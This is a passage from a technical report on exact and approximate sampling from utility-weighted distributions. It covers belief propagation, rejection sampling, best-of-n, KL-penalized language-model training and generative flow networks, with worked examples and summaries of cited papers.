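A utility that depends on the whole history can remove the chain structure. Suppose the planner in the 20-step chain loses a point whenever it enters a state it has visited before. Any two steps might now repeat the same state, so all 190 pairs interact and the treewidth rises to 19. The removal method would need a table with 10^20 entries, as many as there are histories.

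The planner can handle this penalty by adding the set of visited states to its description of the current state, because the penalty depends only on that set. With ten states, there are 5,120 combinations of a current state and a set of visited ones, and the backward pass takes about a million multiplications. With a hundred states, there are more than 10^31 combinations, which makes the backward pass impractical. At a low enough temperature, the planner would have to find a route that visits every state exactly once, if one exists, and deciding whether a map has such a route is as hard as SAT.

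Exact sampling with a history-dependent utility therefore takes little computation if a small running memory is enough to calculate the utility. For example, a penalty for visiting one particular state more than three times needs only a counter.

Kappen and colleagues use a counter across agents instead of across time. Their hunters earn a large reward if at least two of them reach the same stag, and a small one for catching a hare alone. The reward factor depends on every hunter's position, so computing even one message from it requires a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of hunters. Kappen and colleagues replace it with a chain of factors, each covering at most three variables, that counts the hunters at each stag as zero, one or more than one. The new factors still form loops, and exact sampling remains feasible only for a few hunters.

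### Belief propagation on a graph with loops

People usually run belief propagation anyway, updating each variable's messages from its neighbors' latest ones until the messages stop changing. This gives exact answers on a tree, but on a graph with loops a message can travel back to the variable where it started, and the update then counts that variable's own information again as if it were independent evidence.

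Three yes-or-no choices are enough to show the error. Under the prior, the first choice is "yes" with probability 2/3 and the other two are each "yes" with probability 1/2. The utility is the number of pairs that agree. By symmetry, exact sampling keeps the probability of "yes" for the first choice at 2/3 at every temperature. Belief propagation gives 70% at T = 1 and 96% at T = 1/3, because lowering the temperature strengthens the links between choices, and stronger links return more of the original message to the first choice.

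The messages may also never settle. Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, name this as one of two obstacles, the other being that the algorithm's accuracy is unclear even when the messages do settle. But Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, found that whenever the messages settled in their tests, the probabilities were surprisingly close to the exact ones. When the messages oscillated, the results had little to do with the right answer. Oscillation is easy to spot after a few rounds, so they suggest using it as a warning. There would be no such warning in the three-choice example, because its messages settle on the wrong answer.

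In the hunting game, Kappen and colleagues found that belief propagation took more rounds as the temperature fell, and at very low temperatures it sometimes failed to converge within 500 rounds. The hunters cooperate at those temperatures. In the block-stacking problem, belief propagation worked with four locations but failed to converge with more. A method that passes messages between groups of variables needs more computation, but it found a correct plan every time. *Loop corrections for approximate inference* describes another method, which removes a variable to break the loops through it, then estimates how strongly those loops connected its neighbors.

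Belief propagation estimates the probabilities of each variable and of small groups of variables. Even if these estimates are accurate, drawing every variable separately would ignore how the variables depend on each other. The planner instead has to draw one variable, fix its value, run the algorithm again and repeat for the next variable, so errors can build up along the history.

### Utilities that depend on a few directions

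The prior can also be simple in ways that a factor graph doesn't capture. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) extend their earlier work on linear and quadratic utilities for diffusion models to any convex (bowl-shaped) utility with a bounded slope. The utility must depend on only k weighted sums of the d numbers that make up a history. Their algorithm takes time exponential in k but polynomial in d.

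1. Spread m points over the possible values of the k sums, and find the flat surface that touches the utility function at each point. Because the function is convex, every such surface lies on or below it.
2. Combine the surfaces into a slightly larger utility G, equal to 1 plus the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. G is never below U and never more than 1 + log m above it.
3. Sample from the target distribution for G. The exponential of G is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so the algorithm can choose one of them with the right odds and solve the easy linear problem.
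4. Keep the sample with probability exp(U − G), and otherwise try again.

The last step corrects for the difference between G and U, and takes at most about 2.7m attempts on average. The number of points is at most (1 + 4LR/T)^k, where L is the steepest slope of the utility and R bounds the size of the sums. If LR = 10 and T = 1, this bound is 41 for one direction, 1,681 for two and about 10^16 for ten. If T = 0.1, it is 401 for one direction.

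Convexity is a restrictive condition because it excludes utilities with diminishing returns, which economists usually assume for money. Such utilities are concave, like the intractable rank-one quadratic.

### Moving histories instead of reweighting them

Moitra and colleagues also replace KL divergence, which compares probabilities, with transport distance as the measure of how far the planner is from the prior. Transport distance measures how far histories would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If movement is penalized by squared distance, the planner draws x from the prior and moves it to the y that maximizes U(y) − λ‖x − y‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

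| Utility | KL divergence | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Can be hard, even in one direction | Fast |
| Convex, k directions | Exponential in k | Exponential in k |
| Convex, many directions | Can be hard | Can be hard |

"Hard" means that no fast method exists unless NP is contained in BPP. For transport distance, the hardness proof limits the distance instead of penalizing it.

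The concave case becomes easy because the planner is solving a different problem. In the hard example, PARTITION, each entry of x is +1 or −1, depending on which group a number joins. If a division of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 leaves a difference of 2, the transport planner can remove it by shifting each entry by no more than about 0.08. The totals then balance only because the numbers no longer belong entirely to one group or the other, which PARTITION doesn't allow.

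A one-dimensional example from the paper shows how far the two targets can differ. The prior has two equal bumps, at −2 and 2, and the utility is highest at 2. Reweighting puts about 89% of the probability in the right-hand bump. Transport leaves half the probability in each bump but moves the left-hand bump to 0, where the prior density is 3% of its peak. Unlike the exact planner, a transport planner can produce histories with zero prior probability.

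### How much of a realistic model is a tree

Randomly connected models are almost never close to trees. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a theorem that once a random graph has more than a certain number of links per variable, its treewidth almost surely grows in proportion to its size. So even a sparse random model takes exponential time if it is above that threshold.

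Real causes are more orderly, since most things are affected mainly by what is nearby, but exact calculation can still be infeasible. For example, a map of 100 by 100 cells followed over 50 time steps, in which each cell affects only its neighbors, forms a block of 500,000 variables. The smallest cut through the middle of this block crosses about 5,000 variables, so an exact calculation needs tables with something like 2^5,000 entries. A single variable that affects everything, such as the price of oil, is much less of a problem because the planner can repeat the calculation for each possible price. Such a variable adds at most one to the treewidth.

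Exact sampling is most likely to take little computation in small models, or in large ones whose parts barely interact. Kappen and colleagues give the examples of robot joints and teams of agents, which move independently until a task couples them. An agent could also plan with a coarse model of a few dozen variables and handle the details some other way, but its samples would then be exact only for the coarse model.

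Large neural world models don't have this structure. In a language model each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the graph connects every pair of tokens and the treewidth is nearly the length of the text. DaemonicSigil allowed for this with a second design, ThermodynamicBot-N, in which a neural network approximates the whole calculation. Where ThermodynamicBot-F does apply, it samples exactly according to the utility function's scores, even for histories that the function scores too highly by mistake.

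## Drawing candidates from the prior and choosing among them

A planner with a large neural world model can still run it forward to draw histories from the prior and score them. Rejection sampling draws one history at a time until one passes a random test. Importance resampling and best-of-n both draw a batch, but importance resampling picks one history at random according to weight, while best-of-n keeps the top scorer. All three use the model only as a source of samples, so they can never output a history they haven't drawn.

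### Rejection sampling

The general procedure is:

1. Choose a bound U* that no history's utility exceeds.
2. Draw a history h from the prior.
3. Keep it with probability exp((U(h) − U*)/T). Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each attempt outputs h with probability p(h) exp((U(h) − U*)/T). The factor exp(−U*/T) is the same for every history, so the accepted histories follow the target distribution exactly. An attempt succeeds with probability Z/exp(U*/T), so the planner needs exp(U*/T)/Z draws on average. With U* set to the highest possible score, this average equals the largest value of P(h)/p(h), which is Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient. In the twenty-choice problem, the planner needs an average of 1,994 draws at T = 1 and about 917,000 at T = 0.2.

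A bound that is too high wastes draws. Setting U* to 25 instead of 20 multiplies the number of draws by e^5, or 148, at T = 1. If the bound is too low, the planner keeps every history that scores above it and no longer favors the best of them. It then samples exactly, but for a utility function that stops rising at U*. With U* = 15 and T = 1, the planner needs only 18 draws and its mean score is 13.8 instead of 14.6, but the perfect plan appears once in 58,000 runs instead of once in 526. (As T approaches zero with U* fixed, the planner draws from the prior until something scores at least U*, which makes it a quantilizer, a planner that picks at random from the top fraction of its options.)

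Ortega and colleagues use this procedure as a model of how an agent with limited resources chooses. They call U* an aspiration level, and the agent takes the first option that is good enough. The random test requires only the utility of the plan being tested, so the agent can examine many candidates in parallel. Establishing that a plan is the best would require comparing it with every other plan. The random order also protects the agent from an opponent who arranges the options so that the good ones come last.

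Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to 1/T. At T = 0.1 the formula gives about 19, and it would give the same for a billion policies. They conclude that the effort doesn't depend on the number of options, provided the distribution of utilities keeps its shape, which is a strong condition. It holds in their simulation, where one policy in twenty is within 0.1 of the top score however many policies there are, but not in the twenty-choice problem, where adding choices makes nearly perfect plans rarer. With forty choices at T = 1, the planner would need about four million draws.

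The number of draws also varies from run to run. At T = 1, the planner must allow for about 9,200 draws to be 99% sure of getting an answer.

### Importance resampling

A planner with a fixed budget can use every draw instead of waiting for one to pass:

1. Draw n histories from the prior.
2. Give each one the weight exp(U/T).
3. Pick one of them with probability proportional to its weight.

This method needs no bound on utility. As n grows, the average weight in the batch approaches Z, and the output approaches the target distribution. With a finite batch, the output is too close to the prior, because an excellent history also raises the total by which the planner divides. At T = 1, the perfect plan weighs 1,994 times as much as the average plan. If it turns up in a batch of 100, the planner picks it about 95% of the time. Its overall probability is therefore about 95 times its prior probability,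 but it should be 1,994 times.

### Why the cost grows exponentially

Every rule for choosing among n draws has a similar limit. A given history h appears in the batch with probability at most n × p(h), so no rule can multiply its probability by more than n. The output distribution is therefore at most log n nats from the prior. Drawing ten times as many histories raises this limit by about 2.3 nats, and moving 13 nats takes at least e^13 draws, about 440,000.

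*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that roughly exp(KL(P‖p)) draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, which uses weighted draws to estimate averages under the target distribution. The result also holds when Z is unknown and the planner divides by the sum of the weights. In the twenty-choice problem, the rule gives about 9 draws at T = 1 and 470,000 at T = 0.2.

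The rule follows from the definition of KL divergence as the average of log(P(h)/p(h)) over histories h drawn from the target distribution P. If this logarithm doesn't vary much, a typical history drawn from P is about exp(KL) times as likely under P as under the prior p. Such histories make up nearly all of the target distribution, so they make up about exp(−KL) of the prior. At T = 1, for example, plans with at least 13 right choices account for 86% of the target distribution but only 13% of the prior, or about one draw in eight.

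Nine draws are still too few for a good sample. The best of nine averages 13.3, while the target distribution averages 14.6. The exponent in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule can be off by roughly the standard deviation of log(P(h)/p(h)), which is about 2 in this problem, so the required number of draws could easily be seven times larger. The rule is most informative in large problems, where the divergence is much greater than this standard deviation. With a thousand choices at T = 1, the divergence is 111 and the standard deviation is 14.

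Their guaranteed error also falls slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) calculates that part of it shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of draws, so reducing that part tenfold takes 10,000 times as many draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their upper bounds may not be tight.

An older approach sets the number of draws by the variance of the weights. This leads to the average of P(h)/p(h) over the target distribution, which is 1 plus a quantity called the chi-squared divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) states necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of this average. The three measures give quite different numbers at T = 1:

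| Measure | T = 1 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 9 | 470,000 |
| Average of P(h)/p(h) | 48 | 802,000 |
| Largest P(h)/p(h), the cost of rejection sampling | 1,994 | 917,000 |

A few rare histories with very large weights can dominate the average, and Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the average often overstates the number of draws needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* notes that the variance can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. At low temperatures the choice of measure matters less, because the target distribution concentrates on the perfect plan and all three measures approach 1,048,576.

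If the planner knows only the KL divergence, the worst case requires many more draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, derive the smallest error that any rule for picking one of n draws can guarantee. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For KL divergence, this error is roughly KL/log n, so halving it means squaring the number of draws.

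Improving the distribution a planner draws from can help far more than increasing the number of draws. The planner can use any distribution q that covers the same histories, as long as it weights each history by p(h) exp(U(h)/T)/q(h). The number of draws needed then depends on how far the target distribution is from q. Suppose q gets each of the twenty choices right 60% of the time instead of 50%. At T = 0.2, the exp(KL) rule then gives 13,000 draws instead of 470,000. If q is right 90% of the time, the rule gives about 5, and rejection sampling needs about 7 draws instead of 917,000.

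### What best-of-n samples from

Best-of-n has no temperature, and its distance from the prior depends mainly on n. To calculate it, give each history a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the prior that scores no higher. If there are no ties and no single history is likely, draws from the prior have uniformly distributed ranks. All n draws rank below u with probability u^n, so the best one's rank has density n u^(n−1), compared with a constant 1 under the prior. The divergence is therefore

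KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫ n u^(n−1) log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the integrals run from 0 to 1 and the last one equals −1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that, without ties, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the largest prior probability of any output. The formula is accurate when the planner is unlikely to draw the same output twice.

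In the twenty-choice problem, the best of 10,000 plans scores 18 in 68% of runs and averages 18.06. The divergence from the prior is 7.9 nats, slightly below the formula's 8.2 because many plans tie. The exact planner reaches the same average at T = 0.45 with a divergence of 7.5 nats, but its scores are more spread out. It draws the perfect plan 13% of the time, compared with 0.9% for best-of-n. It also scores 16 or less 12% of the time, which almost never happens with best-of-n.

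The two planners differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every utility has no effect on it. If the perfect plan still scored 20 but every other plan scored 0, the exact planner at T = 1 would almost always draw the perfect plan. The best of 10,000 would still be perfect only 0.9% of the time, because the planner can only choose a plan it has drawn.

Best-of-n has a density relative to the prior proportional to u^(n−1), where u is a history's utility rank under the prior, scaled from 0 to 1. This equals exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n behaves like an exact planner whose utility is T(n − 1) log u. Near the top rank, log u is close to u − 1, so best-of-n is close to the target distribution when utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For such utilities, the best of ten draws is within 0.005 nats of the target distribution with the same mean utility. *Inference-Time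 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution instead of fixing it, which reduces the gap to less than 0.001 nats for evenly spread utilities and the same mean.

### Restoring the temperature

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) chooses a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/T), instead of always choosing the top scorer. This is importance resampling. When the temperature T is very high, it returns a random draw from the prior, and as T approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, use the zero-temperature limit to steer an image generator during generation, instead of choosing among finished images.

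If c is the average of P(h)/p(h) over the target distribution, minus 1, the 2025 paper proves that the output P_n satisfies

KL(P‖P_n) ≤ log(1 + c/n).

The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. In the twenty-choice problem at T = 1, c is 47, so the error is at most 0.39 nats with 100 draws and 0.01 nats with about 4,700 draws. Since rejection sampling gives an exact sample after 1,994 draws on average, importance resampling saves draws only if the planner can accept a rougher sample.

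Lowering the temperature without increasing n makes the planner behave more like best-of-n than like a sampler from the low-temperature target distribution. At T = 0.2, the mean score under the target distribution is 19.9, but only 18% of batches of 10,000 plans contain one that scores 19 or more. The bound on the error at this temperature is 4.4 nats.

When utility is a sum of separate parts, the planner can resample each part separately. At T = 0.2, keeping the error of whole-plan resampling below 0.01 nats would take about 80 million plans, according to the bound. If the choices are resampled separately, fewer than 2,000 draws per choice are enough, about as much work as drawing 2,000 plans. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds the same exponential difference for long texts with additive scores. It also notes that real scores for text are almost never additive, and that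 the planner would have to run the scoring model at every step.

The same draws can also be used with a different prior. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add (α − 1) log p(h) to each candidate's score before resampling, so the output approaches a distribution proportional to p(h)^α exp(U(h)/T). An α above 1 favors histories that were already likely under the original prior.

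### Coverage and a cheaper target

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well a planner can do when its utility function only estimates the true value of histories. Their prior is a language model, and their utility function is a reward model, a second network that scores responses. They compare the planner with a target, a better distribution over responses. Average coverage, C, is the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its prior probability, averaged over responses drawn from the target.

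Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own responses. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has problems on which it falls short of the better distribution by at least √C × ε/4 in real worth. Best-of-n can't always come close to this limit. With the best n, its guaranteed shortfall is proportional to (C × ε²)^(1/3), which is larger when ε is small. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two figures are 0.03 and 0.1. If the largest ratio is small as well as the average, best-of-n does nearly as well as possible when n is a little above the largest ratio. Too many draws make the results worse, because the choice begins to depend on the reward model's errors.

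Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the prior instead of the KL divergence. The best distribution under this penalty gives each response the weight

w(h) = max(0, (U(h) − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the average weight under the prior equal to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of draws, then uses rejection sampling with these weights. If no response passes within the budget, it returns an ordinary draw from the language model. Weights that rise in a straight line stay much smaller than exponential ones. If R is the highest possible score, rejection sampling needs roughly R/β draws, where the exponential weights can require about exp(R/β).

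In the twenty-choice problem, once λ is known, these weights can match the exact planner's mean of 14.6 at T = 1 with an average of 66 draws instead of 1,994. However, the resulting plans no longer follow the target distribution. Plans with 12 or fewer right choices never appear, though they make up 14% of the exact planner's draws, and the perfect plan is 30 times rarer than under the exact planner.

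With a suitable β, the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of optimal, and extra draws never make it perform worse than its guarantee. The right β depends on C and ε, which the planner may not know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, multiple-choice science and mathematics, and harder mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 draws per question. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n made the language model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model for Phi-3-Mini, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favored InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned β but kept n fixed. They suggest that best-of-n did well because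 each answer was either right or wrong. The ideal distribution then gives every right answer the same multiple of its prior probability, so average coverage equals the largest ratio.

### Learning a bound for each step

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the exponential weights and reduce the computation needed by applying rejection sampling at every step of generation. Their method works with any model that builds its output in stages, such as a language model or a diffusion model. They first train a network to estimate soft values, which account for everything that could follow a partial output.

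Suppose the planner in the twenty-choice problem fixes one choice at a time at T = 1 and knows the exact soft values. After a right first choice, the soft value is 12.8. If the planner used the highest possible score, 20, as its bound, it would need an average of 1,994 tries to settle the first choice. With 12.8 as the bound, it needs an average of 1.46. The same average holds for each later choice if the planner updates the bound, so the whole plan takes about 29 tries, each drawing a single choice.

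A baseline is a function that supplies such a bound for the current partial output. In a realistic model the highest value the next step could reach is unknown, so the method learns a baseline that the next value exceeds with probability at most δ. When the value exceeds the baseline, the planner always accepts that step, which introduces a small error. A lower δ makes the sampling more accurate but slower. The "Chernoff" in the name refers to a standard inequality that uses the average of an exponential to limit the probability of a large value. Training goes through the steps in order and uses the baselines already learned for earlier steps, so each new baseline is trained on the kind of partial outputs it will be applied to.

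Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the total variation distance between their output and that of exact stepwise rejection sampling with the same estimated values. The bound is a sum of one term per step, each proportional to δ and larger when the next value is harder to predict. Errors in the estimated values add to the distance from the true target distribution. In the main language-model test, δ was 0.5, which makes each term at least 1. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for that test, and the evidence for accuracy there is purely experimental.

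The first experiment used a two-dimensional diffusion model and rewarded a region that contains about 0.1% of the model's ordinary output. The learned baselines matched stepwise rejection sampling but used only 5.5 times the computation of one ordinary sample, while rejection sampling used 69 times. They also used about a seventh of the computation that best-of-n used for similar results. Both stepwise methods missed the true target distribution because the estimated values were inaccurate, but taking the best of three outputs from the learned baselines came close to that distribution.

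In another test, the language model LLaDA-8B had to write a three-sentence story with sentences starting with A, B and C, scoring one third for each correct letter:

| Method | Mean score | Computation relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of two | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection, T = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baselines, T = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

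In a final experiment, the value network was trained on 410 prompts and tested on 102 new ones. On the new prompts, methods using the learned baselines scored better than best-of-n for the same amount of computation. These figures exclude the computation used to train the value network and the baselines, so how much computation the methods save overall depends on how many outputs the planner needs afterwards.

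## Training a network to produce the samples

Learned baselines move some of the planner's computation into training, but the planner still has to draw and reject candidates for every decision. Designers can avoid this by training a neural network until its output approximates the target distribution. A single run of the network then produces a history. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later samples. The network takes the agent's current situation as an input, so it can be used for many decisions.

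DaemonicSigil's ThermodynamicBot-N is a planner of this kind, with a network whose output already reflects the weighting by exp(U/T).

### An objective without Z

Let q be the distribution the network samples from, and let J(q) be the expected utility under q minus T times the KL divergence of q from the prior. The maximum of J is T log Z, and J(q) is less than this by exactly T × KL(q‖P). Training that raises J therefore brings q closer to the target distribution P.

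To raise J, training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that increases J fastest:

∇J = the average, over histories h drawn from q, of (U(h) − T log(q(h)/p(h)) − b) × ∇ log q(h).

Here b can be any number that is the same for all histories. Since the probabilities under q always add up to 1, its effect averages out to zero. T log Z is one such number, so training doesn't need to know it. In practice, each round of training has four steps:

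1. Draw a batch of histories from the network.
2. Give each history the score U(h) − T log(q(h)/p(h)).
3. Subtract the average score of the batch.
4. Adjust the weights so that histories with positive scores become more likely and the others less likely.

In the twenty-choice problem, suppose the network gets each choice right with probability x. At T = 1, the slope of J for each choice is 1 − log(x/(1 − x)). The slope is 1 at x = 0.5, where training raises x, and −1.2 at x = 0.9, where training lowers x. It is zero at x = 0.731, the exact planner's probability. If training stopped early at x = 0.6, J would be 11.6, about 0.8 below its maximum, and the network would be about 0.8 nats from the target. At T = 0.2, where rejection sampling needs 917,000 draws per plan, a trained network still makes only twenty choices.

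If the world involves chance, the result depends on what the network generates. A network that generates whole histories, including the chance events, can raise J by generating lucky ones. In the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, perfect training would make it gamble 99.8% of the time. If the network chooses only the actions and a simulator supplies the outcomes, the outcome probabilities are the same in q and p, so they cancel. Training then leads to Levine's repair, and the agent gambles 38% of the time. One simulated outcome per action is enough, because J contains the utility rather than its exponential. ThermodynamicBot-N, as DaemonicSigil describes it, approximates the full distribution over histories, so it would also favor histories with lucky chance events.

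### Language models as samplers

Developers often use this objective to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train a language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. From that score, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the trained model from the original.

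Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the penalty as this report does in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The original language model is the prior, the reward is evidence about which texts are wanted, and training approximates the posterior, which is the target distribution with the reward as U. The mathematics was already in Levine's tutorial. Without the penalty, the best possible model would produce only the highest-scoring text, however accurate the rewards were.

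Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, so a trained model can fail because its target is wrong or because it is far from its target. They had no explanation for why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The target distribution shows the same pattern if utilities under the prior follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, since its mean utility then exceeds the prior's by σ√(2 KL) as T falls. In the twenty-choice problem at T = 1, this formula gives a gain of 4.7 points, and the actual gain is 4.6. This agreement doesn't show that a network partway through training follows the same curve.

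Later papers have reused the result in other settings. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for an agent's whole trajectory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses it to describe fine-tuning as conditioning a predictive model, but adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a given divergence.

### Two good groups and room for one

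When a network can't represent the target distribution, the KL divergence in J determines which approximation it is trained towards. Suppose an agent has to leave home within an 80-minute period. Leaving in the first or last ten minutes avoids the rush hour and has utility 5. Leaving in the sixty minutes between has utility 0. With a uniform prior and T = 1, the exact planner leaves early 49% of the time, late 49% of the time, and in the rush hour 2% of the time.

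Now suppose the sampler can only choose a window, with a first and a last minute, and pick evenly from the minutes inside it. The highest J for any distribution is 3.63. Two windows compare as follows:

| Window | Expected utility | J | KL(q‖P) | KL(P‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 5.00 | 2.92 | 0.71 | Infinite |
| All 80 minutes | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.38 | 1.27 |

Training on J selects a ten-minute window at one end. Both ends have the same J, so which one it selects depends on the initial weights or chance during training. The reverse KL, KL(q‖P), averages over the sampler's own draws, so it heavily penalizes draws in the rush hour. Omitting all the late departures adds only log(1/0.49), or 0.71 nats. The forward KL, KL(P‖q), averages over draws from the target. Almost half of these are late departures, which the early window can't produce, so training on the forward KL selects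 the full 80 minutes. The agent then leaves in the rush hour 75% of the time.

The average utility does not show that a group is missing, since the early window averages 5.00, slightly more than the exact planner's 4.90. But the sampler no longer keeps equally good histories in their prior proportions. The size of this distortion also depends on the temperature. Above about T = 1.8, J is higher for the full period than for either end.

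### When the target itself has one peak

Researchers often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that these labels apply only when the sampler is too restricted to match the target. In their demonstration, a single bell curve showed this difference, but a flexible table of probabilities came close to the target with either KL.

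A large language model can represent many groups of answers, so a loss of variety may come from the target distribution rather than from the network's limits. Developers often set the temperature T very low. At T = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one text e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as another with the same prior probability. Equal rewards leave the prior odds unchanged, so a correct answer that the original model rarely gives stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one.

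GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, giving the same reward, 1, for either number. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the original model was already more likely to write. The target also makes 1 more likely than 2, so any run that ended up writing only 2 missed the target.

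The remedy adds a bonus of T log(p(z)/p(h)) to the reward for each good answer h, where z is the good answer in the batch with the highest prior probability. This cancels the differences in prior probability between good answers, and in many runs the network then wrote 1 and 2 almost equally often. The method makes the target more varied but doesn't help a network too restricted to match its target.

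### Training on the other divergence

Minimizing the forward KL requires histories sampled from the target distribution. With those, training would be ordinary supervised learning, which makes each example more likely under the network. But producing such histories is the task the network is supposed to learn.

Some methods work around this by reweighting or filtering histories from another source. Korbak and colleagues cite one such method, published by Khalifa and colleagues in 2021, whose results are comparable to those of the usual objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in imperfect models to the reverse KL and suggests using the forward KL instead. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trains the network to match a reward-based distribution over a batch of its own samples, which approximates the forward KL within that batch. This can preserve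 the balance among groups the network already produces, but if the network has stopped producing late departures, the batch won't contain any.

### Generative flow networks

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, date from 2021 and were a response to the need for varied candidates in scientific discovery. They start from the equation behind the proof that the target distribution maximizes J. If q is the target distribution, then

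log Z + log(q(h)/p(h)) = U(h)/T

for every history h.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) turns this condition into a training objective. The loss for a history is the square of the difference between the two sides, and log Z is an extra trainable parameter, which the researchers found it helpful to update faster than the rest. If every possible history has zero loss, the sampler is exact and the learned Z is correct. (When an object can be built in several ways, such as a molecule, the condition has an extra term. A history that unfolds in time can be built in only one way.)

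This loss doesn't guarantee that the network covers every group. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, note that its average gradient matches that of the reverse KL when the training histories come from the network itself. In the departure example, a sampler that uses only the first ten minutes, with a learned log Z of 2.92, has zero loss on every history it draws. The true log Z is 3.63, but the error can't be detected from the training data.

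The advantage of the loss is that the exact target minimizes it wherever the histories come from, provided their source covers everything the target can produce. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes two usual sources, the network run at a different temperature and a mixture of its choices with uniformly random ones. This isn't always enough, as *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows with a network that draws too often from a region it already fits well and misrepresents other likely regions.

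Fawkes and Hartford also replaced the square with other functions, each corresponding to a different divergence when the network trains on its own draws. They tested these functions on a grid with a high-reward area in each of four corners. The versions based on the forward KL and the Hellinger distance found all four areas and fitted the distribution sooner than the standard loss. A version based on the Pearson divergence, which favors peaks even more strongly than the reverse KL, stayed in the first area it found.

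### From random integers to mathematics

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied GFlowNets to language models. Its simplest task was to generate a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model's distribution was 3.37 nats from uniform, and GFlowNet training reduced this to 0.0000975 nats. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, taught the model to write valid numbers but left some far more common than others.

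In a harder task, they sampled the reasoning that leads from a question to its known answer. The prior is the language model's probability of writing the reasoning after the question, the utility is the log probability of the answer given the question and reasoning, and T = 1. Their loss uses the network's probability of stopping at each point instead of a separate parameter for Z. They also reused old samples in training and included some drawn at other temperatures.

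They tested this on addition and subtraction with a model of six billion parameters, which could use a calculator for one operation at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers:

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The last column shows that the network is less accurate on problems longer than those it trained on, which is a limit of amortization. The percentages measure correct answers, not closeness to the target distribution, which the researchers could calculate only for the random numbers. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists later uses of GFlowNets with language models, including puzzles and prompts for image generators.

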